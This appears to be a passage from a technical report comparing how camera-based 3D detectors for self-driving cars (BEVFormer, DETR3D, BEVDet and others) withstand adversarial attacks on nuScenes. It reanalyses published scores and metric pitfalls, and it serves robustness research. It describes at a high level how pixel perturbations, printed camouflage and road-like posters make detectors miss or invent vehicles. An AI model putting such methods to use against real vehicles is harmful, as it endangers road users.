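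Within a single detector, clean performance did predict which objects would be easier to detect under attack. Large objects were easier to detect than small ones, both on clean pictures and under attack. For Faster R-CNN with the hardened ResNet-50, the COCO average fell from 40.7 to 22.2 on large objects (55% of the clean score) and from 15.0 to 5.6 on small ones (37%).

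## How camera-based 3D detectors work, and how they are scored and attacked

A two-dimensional detector marks a car with a rectangle in the image. A vehicle steering around that car also needs to know its position on the road, its size and how it is moving. Camera-based 3D object detection tries to estimate these from images alone, usually from six cameras that together cover the full circle around the vehicle. For each object in view, the detector returns a class, a position in metres, a length, width and height, a heading angle and a velocity.

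Distance is the hard part. In an ideal camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at the horizontal pixel position

u = f · X / Z + u₀

where f is the focal length in pixels and u₀ is the centre of the picture. Doubling both X and Z leaves u unchanged, so a pixel fixes a direction but not a distance. The detector has to infer distance from cues such as apparent size, and small errors in these cues become large errors in metres.

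*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes the cars that recorded the benchmark most studies of this task use. Their front cameras take images 1,600 pixels wide with a 70° field of view, so the focal length f is about 1,140 pixels. A car 1.5 m tall is therefore about 171 pixels tall in the image at 10 m and 43 pixels at 40 m. A one-pixel error in that height changes the distance estimate by 6 cm at 10 m and 93 cm at 40 m, because the error grows with the square of the distance. The detector also has to estimate the car's true height, since a 1.65 m car at 44 m looks exactly as tall as a 1.5 m car at 40 m. Lidar, a sensor that times laser pulses, measures distance directly, to within 2 cm on these cars, but it costs much more than a camera.

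### Detecting objects in one picture at a time

The simplest approach adds 3D outputs to a two-dimensional detector. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *FCOS3D*, did this with FCOS, the single-stage detector that Li and colleagues later attacked. A backbone turns the picture into feature maps at five scales. At each point on these maps, small output modules predict the object's class and the following numbers:

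- the offset (Δx, Δy) from that point to the place in the picture where the object's 3D centre appears
- the depth d of that centre
- the object's width, length and height
- its heading and its velocity along the ground.

The detector then uses the camera's known geometry to convert the offset and the depth d into a position in space. An error in d moves the whole box along the line of sight, even when the offset is exact.

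FCOS3D also predicts a number called centre-ness, which is close to 1 at points near the object's projected centre and falls towards 0 further away. The confidence of a detection is its class score multiplied by its centre-ness, so an attack can hide an object by lowering either. When several points produce boxes for the same object, a final step keeps the most confident box and discards those that overlap it.

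The "PGD" in PGD-Det stands for "probabilistic and geometric depth" and is unrelated to the PGD attack. Like FCOS3D, PGD-Det predicts each object's depth directly, but it also models how uncertain each estimate is and uses a graph to pass depth information between objects in the same image. *Monocular 2D Camera-based Proximity Monitoring for Human-Machine Collision Warning on Construction Sites* (2023), which uses both detectors, attributes PGD-Det's higher scores on public datasets to its better depth estimates.

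Both detectors process the six images separately, so they treat a lorry that spans two images as two partial objects until the results are merged.

### Lifting features into a bird's-eye view

BEVDet and BEVDepth combine features from all the cameras before they look for objects. A backbone extracts features from each picture, and a depth module estimates how far away the scene is at each pixel. The detector uses the depth and the camera's geometry to place each feature at a point in space. It then collects all the features on a grid of the ground as seen from above, the bird's-eye view (BEV), where the two halves of a lorry split between two pictures sit side by side. A detection module searches this grid for objects.

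In this design, a depth error puts image features in the wrong place on the map before the detector has recognised any objects. If a car is 20 m away and the depth module estimates 25 m, the car's features end up at 25 m on the map, where the road is empty.

Unlike BEVDet, BEVDepth learns depth from lidar. Its training procedure projects lidar points onto the camera images and penalises the depth module wherever its estimate differs from the lidar depth. Once trained, the detector runs on cameras alone.

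### Searching the pictures from 3D

DETR3D, PETR and BEVFormer avoid estimating depth by starting from points in 3D space, rather than from pixels, and looking up what the images show there. Starting from a pixel would require a depth estimate because the pixel corresponds to many points in space, but each point appears at only one pixel of any camera that sees it.

They do this with queries, lists of numbers that a transformer updates using features from the pictures. In DETR3D, each query stands for a possible object. The detector projects the query's 3D location into the pictures, gathers the features there and uses them to predict a box. PETR instead adds 3D position information to the image features, so its object queries can use position without the projection. BEVFormer's queries stand for cells of a bird's-eye-view map. Each gathers features from the cameras, and the detector then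 finds objects on the completed map.

Inferring distance from images is just as hard for these detectors, but they have no separate depth map that could be wrong.

Researchers disagree about which of these are BEV models. Xie and colleagues apply the term to all three. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, reserve it for detectors that build an explicit map of features from above, so they count BEVFormer as a BEV model but not DETR3D, which they group with FCOS3D. They did not test PETR, but their definition would exclude it too, because it builds no such map. The two papers' findings about "BEV models" may therefore concern different groups of detectors.

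### Using earlier frames

A single image contains hardly any information about speed, so some detectors also use earlier frames. BEVDet4D and BEVDepth4D, where "4D" means that time is the fourth dimension, combine the current frame's features with those of one recent frame. BEVFormer builds each frame's map using the map from the previous frame, which was itself built using the one before, so information can persist over many frames. BEVFormer can also run without earlier frames, and Xie and colleagues tested it both ways.

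### nuScenes and matching by distance

The nuScenes benchmark contains 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Annotators labeled two frames per second, drawing about 1.4 million 3D boxes around objects. About a fifth of the frames show rain, and about an eighth were recorded at night. The detection task covers ten classes, including cars, pedestrians, bicycles, traffic cones and barriers. Researchers train on 700 scenes and usually report results on the 150 validation scenes. *OmniScene* (2025), a paper on driving systems, still calls nuScenes a standard benchmark.

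Two-dimensional benchmarks score a detection by how much the predicted box overlaps the true one, which works badly for camera-based 3D detection. A pedestrian occupies well under a square metre of ground, so a predicted box that is one metre off may not overlap the true one at all, and errors of this size are common when distance is estimated from images. When Caesar and colleagues scored detectors by overlap, average precision for pedestrians and bicycles was zero, so they could not rank the detectors on these classes.

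nuScenes therefore matches by the distance between the predicted and true centres, measured on the ground. It uses four limits: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A box of the right class that is 1.5 m out of place counts as correct at the last two limits and as a false detection at the first two. Size and heading play no part in the match.

nuScenes computes average precision for each class and each limit, but leaves out confidence thresholds at which precision (the share of detections that are correct) or recall (the share of real objects found) is below 10%. If that excludes every threshold, the average precision is zero. The mean over all classes and all four limits is mAP.

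### The nuScenes Detection Score

mAP contains no information about size, heading or speed, so Caesar and colleagues combined it with five errors in the nuScenes Detection Score:

NDS = [ 5 · mAP + Σ ( 1 − min(1, error) ) ] / 10

The sum runs over the five errors, which cover only detections that match a real object to within 2 m. Each error is averaged over the classes to which it applies, so the heading and velocity errors leave out traffic cones, which have neither. Each term in the sum lies between 0 and 1, so mAP can contribute up to half of the score and the five errors together up to the other half.

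The table applies the formula to two detectors. The first is PETR, which Xie and colleagues attacked with ten steps of AutoPGD from AutoAttack. The second is the detector in *OmniScene*, tested on clean images.

| Error | What it measures | PETR, attacked | Adds to sum | *OmniScene*, clean | Adds to sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | distance between centres, in metres | 1.0032 | 0 | 0.555 | 0.445 |
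| Size | 1 minus the overlap once position and heading are aligned | 0.6438 | 0.3562 | 0.279 | 0.721 |
| Heading | difference in angle, in radians | 0.8749 | 0.1251 | 0.542 | 0.458 |
| Velocity | difference in metres per second | 1.2613 | 0 | 0.256 | 0.744 |
| Attribute | 1 minus the share of correct attributes, such as sitting or standing | 0.6482 | 0.3518 | 0.189 | 0.811 |
| Total | | | 0.8331 | | 3.179 |

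Under attack, PETR's mAP is 0.0094, which adds 5 × 0.0094 = 0.047 to the numerator of its NDS. The error terms add 0.8331, so the NDS is (0.047 + 0.8331) / 10 = 0.0880, and about 95% of it comes from them. For the clean detector, with an mAP of 0.418, the error terms supply about 60% of the NDS.

NDS can thus stay well above zero when a detector finds almost nothing reliably, because the errors are measured only on the objects it did find. Some of these errors are also easy to keep low. Pedestrians are all roughly the same size, so a box that lands near one and has the right class usually has about the right dimensions. Attributes are also easy to guess. One of the lidar detectors that Caesar and colleagues tested gave every object the most common attribute of its class, and its attribute error was only 0.37.

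nuScenes has a safeguard against this, but it is a partial one. If a detector finds fewer than 10% of the objects in a class, all its errors for that class count as 1 and add nothing. A detector that matches no objects at all therefore gets an NDS of exactly zero. But Caesar and colleagues describe no similar minimum for precision. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 pedestrians in scenes that contain 100, and 20 of its boxes match a real one. Its recall is 20%, so its errors count. Its precision is 2%, and if it does no better among its most confident boxes, its average precision is zero.

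With PETR, many classes probably did fall below the 10% minimum. Its average size error was 0.64, which means that about half of the ten classes were below the minimum if the others had an error of about 0.28, as is usual on clean pictures. The attack may not be the only reason, because some classes may be rare in nuScenes-mini, the small subset on which Xie and colleagues ran their attacks to save computation. Their clean scores come from the full validation set, so a retained share calculated from these scores compares two different sets of pictures.

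NDS and mAP can also rank detectors differently. Under the same attack, BEVDet had more than twice PETR's mAP but a lower NDS. On clean images, the version of BEVDet that uses an earlier frame scores 0.080 higher in NDS than the one that does not (0.457 against 0.377). Its mAP is only 0.023 higher, which accounts for 0.011 of the NDS difference. The rest comes from smaller errors, probably mostly in velocity.

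The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists NDS as a metric that supports robustness, meaning performance across varied conditions and types of object. A high NDS on the ordinary test set is a clean score, measured without an attacker.

### What the attacker tries to make worse

A gradient attack on a classifier raises the loss on the correct label. A 3D detector has many outputs to attack, and the choice among them affects which detectors look robust.

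Xie and colleagues used two objectives. Both begin by matching the detector's predictions to real objects by centre distance, as nuScenes does. The classification attack then raises

L_cls = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log pᵢ

where N is the number of objects and pᵢ is the score that the detector gives to the correct class of object i. Success means that the detector assigns the wrong class or loses confidence in the right one. The localisation attack leaves the class alone and raises

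L_loc = (1/N) · Σᵢ ( |position error| + |heading error| + |velocity error| )

The localisation attack lowers mAP only if it pushes a box past one of the four distance limits. Changes in heading and velocity can lower NDS but not mAP, and some of them don't affect NDS either, because the formula caps every error at 1. Detectors that use only one frame may exceed that cap even on clean images. MonoDIS, the best camera-only entry in the 2019 nuScenes challenge, had an average velocity error of 1.55 m/s on clean images, so its velocity term was already zero and an attack that doubled the error would not change it.

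Zhu and colleagues instead raised the detector's whole training loss, which covers every quantity it learned to predict. This affects comparisons in two ways. First, the attack uses the weights that the detector's designers chose. FCOS3D's loss gives errors in size and heading a weight of 1, depth 0.2 and velocity 0.05, so an attack on it gives little weight to velocity. The same attack is therefore somewhat different on a detector with other weights. Second, a training loss also penalises detections where there is no object. The attacker can raise it by making the detector report cars on an empty road, which lowers precision and therefore mAP. The objectives of Xie and colleagues cover only real objects, and their attack stops once no prediction matches one, so any false detections are a side effect.

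The two studies also set attack strength differently. Zhu and colleagues varied the budget from 0.1 to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 and always took ten PGD steps. Xie and colleagues fixed the budget at 5, presumably on the same scale, and took from 1 to 50 steps, each of which changed a pixel value by 0.1. A ten-step attack could therefore move a pixel value by no more than 1, apart from the random noise at the start, and only the 50-step attack could use the whole budget. Their main results average over all these strengths, so they include some very weak attacks.

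### Sizing and placing patches

In their patch attacks, both studies put one patch on every object, centred on the point in the picture where the centre of the object's 3D box appears. They scaled each patch to the rectangle the box occupies in the picture, because a printed patch looks smaller from further away. A patch of fixed size in pixels would cover little of a nearby bus but could completely cover a distant pedestrian.

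Zhu and colleagues used patches of 1% to 10% of the rectangle's size. Xie and colleagues used scales from 0.1 to 0.4 but did not specify whether these refer to the patch's sides or its area. A patch with a scale of 0.4 would cover 16% of the rectangle if the scale refers to sides and 40% if it refers to area, so results for patches that appear similar in size may not be comparable.

Some of the damage from an adversarial patch comes simply from hiding part of the object, as any patch would. In a test by Xie and colleagues on KITTI, an older driving benchmark, PGD-Det scored 64.4 on the easy objects without patches, 53.6 with patches of random noise and 44.2 with an adversarial patch. Covering the objects therefore accounted for more than half of the loss. Without the random patch as a baseline, the whole loss would have seemed to come from the adversarial pattern.

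Patches also differ in how widely one pattern has to work. In the strongest setting, the attacker computes a new pattern for each object in each picture. Finding one pattern that works on all cars, or on every object in the dataset, is harder. Zhu and colleagues optimised one pattern for each class, and Xie and colleagues optimised patterns on one detector and tested them on others. Their patterns were designed to make the detector label cars as pedestrians and everything else as cars.

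Patterns computed separately for each image are physically impossible when two cameras see the same object, because the object would carry a different pattern in each image. Neighbouring front and side cameras on the nuScenes cars point 55° apart and each see 70°, so their views overlap by about 15°. Zhu and colleagues avoided the mismatch by fixing the patch to the object in 3D and projecting its four corners into every camera that sees it. The patch's shape then changes with the viewing angle, as a real sticker's would. They added the patches digitally and did not test printed ones on the road.

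### Attacking one frame or every frame

When a detector uses features stored from earlier frames, the result of an attack depends on whether the attacker altered those frames too. In a single-frame attack, the attacker alters only the current frame, so the detector still has clean features from earlier ones. In a continuous attack, the attacker alters every frame, which also corrupts the stored features. The distinction doesn't matter for detectors that use only the current images.

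Single-frame and continuous attacks correspond to different attackers. Someone who briefly tampers with the camera signal carries out something like a single-frame attack. A sticker on a parked car is closer to a continuous attack because it stays in view as long as the car does. It is weaker than a continuous pixel attack, though, because its pattern is fixed, while a pixel attack can use a new perturbation in every frame. Zhu and colleagues modelled the sticker case by giving each object one pattern for a whole scene and raising the average loss over all the scene's frames.

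Xie and colleagues attacked BEVFormer's input frames continuously, but only the current frame for BEVDet4D and BEVDepth4D. BEVFormer faced the harder test, so the scores alone can't show which way of using earlier frames is more robust.

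## Whether higher-scoring 3D detectors resist attack better

Xie and colleagues conclude that camera-based 3D detectors with better clean scores are not necessarily more robust. In their results, the detector that does better on clean images usually also does better under attack, but there are clear exceptions that support their conclusion. Zhu and colleagues tested fewer detectors with a different attack, and by one metric the detectors' order under attack is nearly the reverse of their clean order. Neither paper reports a rank correlation, so the correlations in this section are new calculations from the published tables.

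### Seventeen configurations of seven designs

Xie and colleagues tested seven designs in 17 configurations, which differ in backbone, training and use of earlier frames. They attacked each configuration with PGD and with patches, targeting either the class or the position of the objects. The adversarial NDS below is their average over these four kinds of attack and all attack strengths. The retained share is this report's own calculation.

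| Detector | Earlier frames | Clean NDS | Adversarial NDS | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-Base | yes | 0.5176 | 0.1445 | 28% |
| BEVDepth4D, ResNet-50 | yes | 0.4844 | 0.2144 | 44% |
| BEVFormer-Small | yes | 0.4786 | 0.1593 | 33% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet-50 | yes | 0.4570 | 0.1586 | 35% |
| PETR, VoVNet | no | 0.4550 | 0.1529 | 34% |
| DETR3D, class-balanced | no | 0.4342 | 0.1953 | 45% |
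| DETR3D | no | 0.4223 | 0.1758 | 42% |
| BEVDepth, ResNet-101 | no | 0.4167 | 0.1533 | 37% |
| BEVFormer-Base | no | 0.4128 | 0.1585 | 38% |
| PGD-Det | no | 0.4089 | 0.1441 | 35% |
| BEVDepth, ResNet-50 | no | 0.4057 | 0.1493 | 37% |
| BEVDet, Swin-Tiny | no | 0.4037 | 0.1074 | 27% |
| FCOS3D | no | 0.3949 | 0.1339 | 34% |
| BEVDet, ResNet-101 | no | 0.3864 | 0.1267 | 33% |
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | no | 0.3770 | 0.1069 | 28% |
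| PETR, ResNet-50 | no | 0.3667 | 0.1193 | 33% |
| BEVFormer-Small | no | 0.2623 | 0.1315 | 50% |

BEVFormer-Base with earlier frames is the clearest exception. It has the highest clean NDS, 0.5176, but its adversarial NDS is only 0.1445. DETR3D trained with class balancing, which shows the detector rare classes more often, has a lower clean NDS (0.4342) but a higher adversarial NDS (0.1953). Some detectors that use only the current frame are also exceptions. PETR with the VoVNet backbone scores higher than both versions of DETR3D on clean images but lower than both under attack. BEVDet with a Swin-Tiny backbone scores higher than the ResNet-101 version on clean images (0.4037 against 0.3864) but lower under attack (0.1074 against 0.1267).

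These are exceptions to a fairly strong tendency for detectors with higher clean scores to score higher under attack as well. The rank correlation between clean and adversarial NDS is +0.78 over all 17 configurations. Using mAP instead of NDS gives a similar correlation (+0.80). In 109 of the 136 possible pairs, the configuration with the higher clean NDS also has the higher adversarial NDS. One configuration, BEVFormer-Base with earlier frames, accounts for nearly half of the disagreement between the two NDS rankings, and without it their correlation rises to +0.87.

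The correlation between clean NDS and retained share is only +0.10, so clean NDS is almost no help in predicting what fraction of its performance a detector keeps under attack. A higher clean score still tends to raise the adversarial score, even when it is unrelated to the retained share.

The correlation of +0.10 between clean score and retained share is much less stable than the +0.78, because it depends heavily on two configurations at opposite ends of the table. BEVFormer-Base with earlier frames keeps 28%, while BEVFormer-Small without them keeps 50%, the highest share. The Small configuration's clean NDS is far below the rest, perhaps because it had learned to use earlier frames and ran without them, so its score had less room to fall. Without these two configurations, the correlation over the other 15 is +0.56. There is no good reason to exclude them, but a correlation that changes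 this much when they are removed can't establish that clean score and retained share are unrelated.

### How far to trust the +0.78

The attacks ran only on a small subset of nuScenes, which matters less for the rank correlation than for the retained shares. If the subset is about equally harder or easier for all detectors, the clean and adversarial rankings stay the same. The correlation would change only if some detectors found the subset unusually hard compared with others, and checking that would require clean scores on the subset. Eight of the 17 adversarial scores also lie close together, between 0.144 and 0.160, and Xie and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so it's unclear how many detectors would keep their rank in a second run.

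BEVFormer faced a harder test because every frame was attacked, which partly explains both BEVDepth4D's first place under attack and BEVFormer-Base's poor result. Leaving out the four configurations that use earlier frames removes this problem, and the correlation over the remaining 13 is +0.83.

Many of the configurations are also related. Four are versions of BEVDet and four are versions of BEVFormer, so the 17 rows contain much less information than 17 independent designs would. A stricter check compares one version of each design, using only the current frame and a ResNet-101 backbone. Six designs have such a version (PETR does not), and the DETR3D version is the one with ordinary training. The correlation over these six is +0.94, and the two rankings differ only in the order of BEVDepth and BEVFormer-Base. Two random orders of six would agree this closely less than once in a hundred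 tries. The correlation therefore isn't just a result of including related configurations, though six is a small number, and the six differ in image resolution and training.

The average covers four kinds of attack, and the correlation with clean NDS is weaker for one of them. It is +0.68 for pixel attacks on the class, +0.70 for patch attacks on the class and +0.67 for patch attacks on position, but +0.46 for pixel attacks on position. The detectors also rank differently under the two pixel attacks, with a correlation of +0.44 between the rankings. A detector's clean NDS therefore predicts its rank under the pixel attack on position about as well as its score under the pixel attack on the class does.

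### Seven detectors under a different attack

Zhu and colleagues tested five camera-only detectors and two that combine cameras with lidar, TransFusion and BEVFusion. Their PGD attack took ten steps to raise each detector's total training loss. The results below are for a perturbation budget of 1/255, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Adversarial mAP | Clean NDS | Adversarial NDS |
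|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 29.2 | 3.3 | 37.2 | 6.8 |
| FCOS3D | 29.8 | 9.3 | 37.7 | 19.1 |
| BEVDepth | 33.2 | 3.7 | 40.4 | 7.0 |
| DETR3D | 34.7 | 1.8 | 42.2 | 15.9 |
| BEVFormer | 37.0 | 1.6 | 47.9 | 11.7 |
| TransFusion (with lidar) | 67.2 | 48.7 | 70.9 | 61.4 |
| BEVFusion (with lidar) | 68.5 | 30.7 | 71.4 | 50.1 |

Among the five camera-only detectors, BEVFormer has the highest mAP on clean images and the lowest under the PGD attack. It keeps 4% of its clean mAP, while FCOS3D keeps 31%. The paper's main text gives BEVFormer's mAP under PGD as 6.3, but the appendix tables give 1.6 for PGD and 6.3 for the one-step attack FGSM. The error makes BEVFormer look more robust than it was, so correcting it strengthens the paper's point about this detector.

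For the five camera-only detectors under the same attack, the rank correlation between clean and adversarial scores is −0.70 by mAP and +0.30 by NDS. The correlations differ because the attack leaves so little mAP that the five error terms in NDS determine the order. DETR3D's mAP of 1.8 under attack contributes 0.9 points to its NDS of 15.9, and the rest comes from the error terms, which are measured only on the few objects it still matched. BEVDet has nearly twice DETR3D's mAP but less than half its NDS.

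Adding the two lidar detectors changes the correlation from −0.70 to +0.36 when measured by mAP, and raises it to +0.71 when measured by NDS. Both detectors have far higher clean scores than the camera-only detectors and keep much more of them under attack, because the attack altered only the images and left the lidar data intact. The positive correlations therefore mostly reflect the advantage of a second, unattacked sensor, and provide little evidence about whether better camera-only detectors are more robust.

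None of these numbers is strong evidence. Five detectors can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 14 of those, or about 12%, give a correlation of −0.70 or lower, so chance could easily produce the result. The correlation also depends on near-ties, such as the one between DETR3D and BEVFormer, which differ by 0.2 points of mAP under attack. The results show that a camera-only detector can lead on clean images and come last under attack, but not that this is the general rule.

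### The same five detectors under other attacks

Zhu and colleagues also ran one-step and patch attacks on the same detectors. For the five camera-only detectors, the correlation between clean and adversarial scores ranges from strongly negative to almost perfectly positive. The patches in this table are 5% of the size of the object's bounding rectangle.

| Attack | Correlation by mAP | Correlation by NDS |
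|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps, budget 1/255 | −0.70 | +0.30 |
| PGD, 10 steps, budget 0.1/255 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| FGSM, budget 1/255 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Patch computed for each object in each picture | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| One patch for each class | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| One patch for each object throughout a scene | +0.90 | +0.90 |

The detectors' ranking under attack stays closest to their ranking by clean score when the attacker has to find one pattern that works in many images. When each object carries the same patch for a whole scene, BEVFormer's NDS falls from 47.9 to 35.0, the best result of the five detectors. BEVFormer does much worse when the attacker can compute a new perturbation for every frame. A printed sticker stays the same from frame to frame, so for attacks that someone could carry out on a street, this small set gives more support to choosing by clean score than the PGD result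 suggests. But with only five models, a correlation of +0.90 or higher comes up by chance about once in 24 times.

Xie and colleagues tested close counterparts of these five detectors. The clean scores of each pair are within half a point of NDS, except for FCOS3D, where Xie and colleagues used a better version. Across the five designs, the correlation between clean and adversarial mAP is +0.90 in their averaged results and −0.70 in the PGD test of Zhu and colleagues. The choice of models can't explain a difference this large.

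Attack strength is one possible explanation. Xie and colleagues include very weak attacks in their averages, and these tend to leave detectors close to their clean order. But in the other study the correlation by mAP is already −0.40 at a budget of 0.1/255, so weak attacks don't always preserve the order. The attack's objective probably matters more, since only the attack on the whole training loss targets false detections as well as real objects. FCOS3D's rank changes most between the two studies. It is first of the five under the training-loss attack but last under the pixel attack on position, which also lowers its average.

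### How a stronger attack changes the order

Xie and colleagues attacked five detectors with FGSM and with AutoPGD from AutoAttack. The table gives scores under FGSM aimed at the class and under ten steps of AutoPGD.

| Detector | NDS, FGSM | NDS, AutoPGD | mAP, FGSM | mAP, AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.2259 | 0.1373 | 0.1406 | 0.0522 |
| PGD-Det | 0.1848 | 0.1700 | 0.0865 | 0.0544 |
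| FCOS3D | 0.1712 | 0.1562 | 0.1104 | 0.0507 |
| PETR | 0.1501 | 0.0880 | 0.0710 | 0.0094 |
| BEVDet | 0.1427 | 0.0766 | 0.0603 | 0.0203 |

DETR3D leads clearly under FGSM but is third by NDS under AutoPGD. Its score is 39% lower under AutoPGD than under FGSM, while the scores of PGD-Det and FCOS3D are less than 10% lower. By mAP, the three detectors are within 0.004 of one another under AutoPGD. Judged by FGSM alone, DETR3D, which also has the best clean score of the three, would seem much more robust than the other two.

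The Carlini-Wagner attack aimed at the class reverses the AutoPGD order of FCOS3D and DETR3D. FCOS3D's NDS is 0.1119, well below its AutoPGD score, while DETR3D's is 0.2765, about twice its AutoPGD score. Ranked by lowest NDS under any of these attacks, PGD-Det (0.149) is first, followed by DETR3D (0.137) and FCOS3D (0.112). This ranking is incomplete because the paper has no result for DETR3D under the Carlini-Wagner attack aimed at position.

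Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest why FGSM makes DETR3D look more robust than it is. As the FGSM budget grew from 2 to 8 out of 255, DETR3D's mAP rose from 9.7 to 12.3, so the attack must have been missing more damaging perturbations. Under PGD, the mAP fell from 0.8 to 0.3 over the same range. Zhu and colleagues attribute the rise under FGSM to a loss that changes direction so quickly that one large step overshoots. BEVFormer shows the same pattern to a smaller degree, but the FGSM scores of FCOS3D and BEVDet keep falling.

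Overshooting is a mild form of gradient masking. Masking may also affect the PGD results, and therefore the rankings, though no one has shown this for these detectors. Extreme masking is unlikely, because ten-step PGD at 8/255 reduces all five camera-only detectors to an mAP of 1.2 or less. But milder masking could still make some detectors' mAP fall more slowly than others' at smaller budgets.

Transfer tests by Xie and colleagues give some reason to suspect gradient masking. They optimised one reusable patch on each of seven detectors and then tested every patch on every detector. BEVDet's mAP was 0.192 with a random pattern, 0.176 with the patch optimised on BEVDet itself, and 0.102 with the patch optimised on FCOS3D. The FCOS3D patch also did more damage to BEVFormer, DETR3D, PETR and BEVDepth than the patches optimised on those detectors. Gradient masking is a standard possible explanation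 when an attack that never used the target's gradients beats one that did.

A simpler explanation is that the patch search worked badly on those five detectors, since Xie and colleagues used the same learning rate for all seven. Under either explanation, a white-box attack did less damage than it could have, and the affected detectors include DETR3D and BEVFormer, which have some of the highest clean scores. If the white-box patch and pixel attacks in the main results also worked less well on them, the correlation of +0.78 is too high. A gradient-free attack, such as Square Attack, could help settle this, but neither study used one.

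### Camouflaged cars

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly developed new attacks rather than ranked many detectors. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered a whole car in an adversarial pattern. They optimised the pattern against BEVFormer-base in a driving simulator, then tested it on that detector and seven other models.

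Their attack targets the detector's internal bird's-eye-view map rather than its final output. The researchers rendered each scene with and without the camouflaged car, then adjusted the pattern to shrink the difference between the two maps in the area around the car, so that the map looked as if the car were not there. They had to restrict the attack to that area because the car took up only about 3% of the map. BEVFormer-base scored 0.618 on a car with normal paint, 0.612 when the attack used the whole map, and 0.191 when it used only the area around the car. The detector still scored 0.564 under an attack on the detection scores, the more obvious target. Either of the two weaker attacks would have made it look robust.

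BEVFormer-base and Cross View Transformer (CVT) have similar clean scores, 0.618 and 0.609, which fall to 0.191 and 0.307 under attack. These results don't show whether clean accuracy predicts robustness, because the two scores measure different things. BEVFormer-base's score is average precision for detecting the car. CVT is a segmentation model, which marks the cells of the map that a vehicle occupies, and its score is the overlap between the marked and true areas. The comparison would be unfair even with a common metric, because the pattern was optimised against BEVFormer-base and only transferred to CVT.

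The five detection models do share a metric, but they are all versions of BEVFormer. Four of them faced a transferred attack, and their ranking under attack is almost the reverse of their clean ranking. BEVFormer-tiny has the lowest clean score (0.514) and the highest score under attack (0.381). The correlation between clean and adversarial scores across these four is −0.80. This could mean that the less accurate versions are more robust, or just that BEVFormer-tiny resembles the source model least. The three segmentation models rank in the same order on clean and adversarial scores.

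Tests by Lyu and colleagues, who added simple defences to BEVFormer-base, show more clearly that similar clean scores can accompany very different adversarial scores. Heavy compression of the camera images left the detector's score on the normally painted car (the clean score) at 0.620 but lowered its score on the camouflaged car (the adversarial score) to 0.113. Strong blurring left the clean score at 0.612 and raised the adversarial score to 0.283, more than double the score with compression. Both tests used the same metric, car and underlying detector, and the clean scores were nearly equal, so the clean score can't explain the difference in adversarial score.

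Lyu and colleagues also printed the pattern, stuck it on a full-size Audi and photographed the car with six cameras arranged as on the nuScenes cars. Of the cars each detector had found in normal paint, the camouflage hid 49.6% from BEVFormer-base, 47.0% from BEVFormer-small, 64.4% from BEVDet and 42.1% from BEVDet with class-balanced training. BEVFormer-base has a much higher clean score on nuScenes than either version of BEVDet, but the share of cars hidden from it fell between theirs. BEVFormer-base was again at a disadvantage because the pattern was optimised against it.

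### Posters and roadside objects

Attackers can also make a detector report a vehicle that isn't there. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) designed posters that look like road surface and digitally placed them 7 to 10 metres from the car in nuScenes scenes. They tested BEVDet, BEVDet4D and BEVFormer, each with two backbones, and counted an attempt as successful if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre.

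| Detector | Backbone | No poster | Photograph of a vehicle | Adversarial poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | ResNet-50 | 1.5% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
| BEVDet | Swin-Tiny | 1.2% | 25.7% | 60.2% |
| BEVDet4D | ResNet-50 | 1.2% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVDet4D | Swin-Tiny | 1.2% | 23.4% | 39.1% |
| BEVFormer | ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |
| BEVFormer | Swin-Tiny | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

BEVDet4D and BEVFormer, which use earlier frames and usually have better clean scores than BEVDet, were fooled less often. This agrees with the positive correlations for reusable patches. But an ordinary photograph of a vehicle, laid flat on the road, fooled BEVDet4D with a ResNet-50 backbone in 45.1% of attempts. The adversarial pattern added only four points, so much of that detector's failure has little to do with adversarial optimisation. The photograph fooled BEVFormer with the same backbone in only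 6.3% of attempts, and nearly all the damage came from the pattern.

The researchers printed a poster on banner fabric and tested it on a detector they had trained for their own camera. The attack succeeded in 49.4% of frames in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. Lighting made more difference here than the choice of detector did in the digital tests.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, place a shaped and coloured object beside a car, without touching it, to make detectors miss the car or put it in the wrong place. They optimise a single object to work from many viewpoints and distances, and report that it degrades several BEV detectors. For lidar-only detectors, *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that shifted points more easily fool high-capacity models that divide space into small cubes than models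 that divide it into vertical columns. It concludes that benchmarks should test whether a design choice improves robustness as well as accuracy.

### What retraining on the attack shows

Lyu and colleagues retrained their models on 500 examples of the camouflaged car. BEVFormer-base then scored 0.615 on that car, almost exactly its original score in normal paint, and CVT recovered to 0.567. Other models recovered less. BEVFormer-small, for example, reached 0.479, compared with 0.721 in normal paint. One segmentation model, Lift-Splat-Shoot, scored 0.614, above its original 0.509 on the normally painted car.

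These figures don't show that the retrained models are robust. The paper reports no new camouflage optimised against them, so the models may only have learned to recognise this pattern as a car. Lift-Splat-Shoot's result is consistent with this, though the extra training on simulated scenes may also have helped. The paper also gives no scores for the retrained models on normally painted cars, so we can't tell whether retraining reduced their clean performance.

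In the poster study, a detector's robustness depended heavily on whether it had seen the attack before. An earlier method produced a single, conspicuous poster that fooled BEVDet in 91% of attempts. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the detectors on images containing the learned posters, that poster's success rate fell below 2%. The road-style posters, which come from a generator that can produce many different ones, still succeeded about 20% of the time after the same fine-tuning, although they had been less effective than the conspicuous poster before it.

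## Which parts of a 3D detector make it more or less fragile

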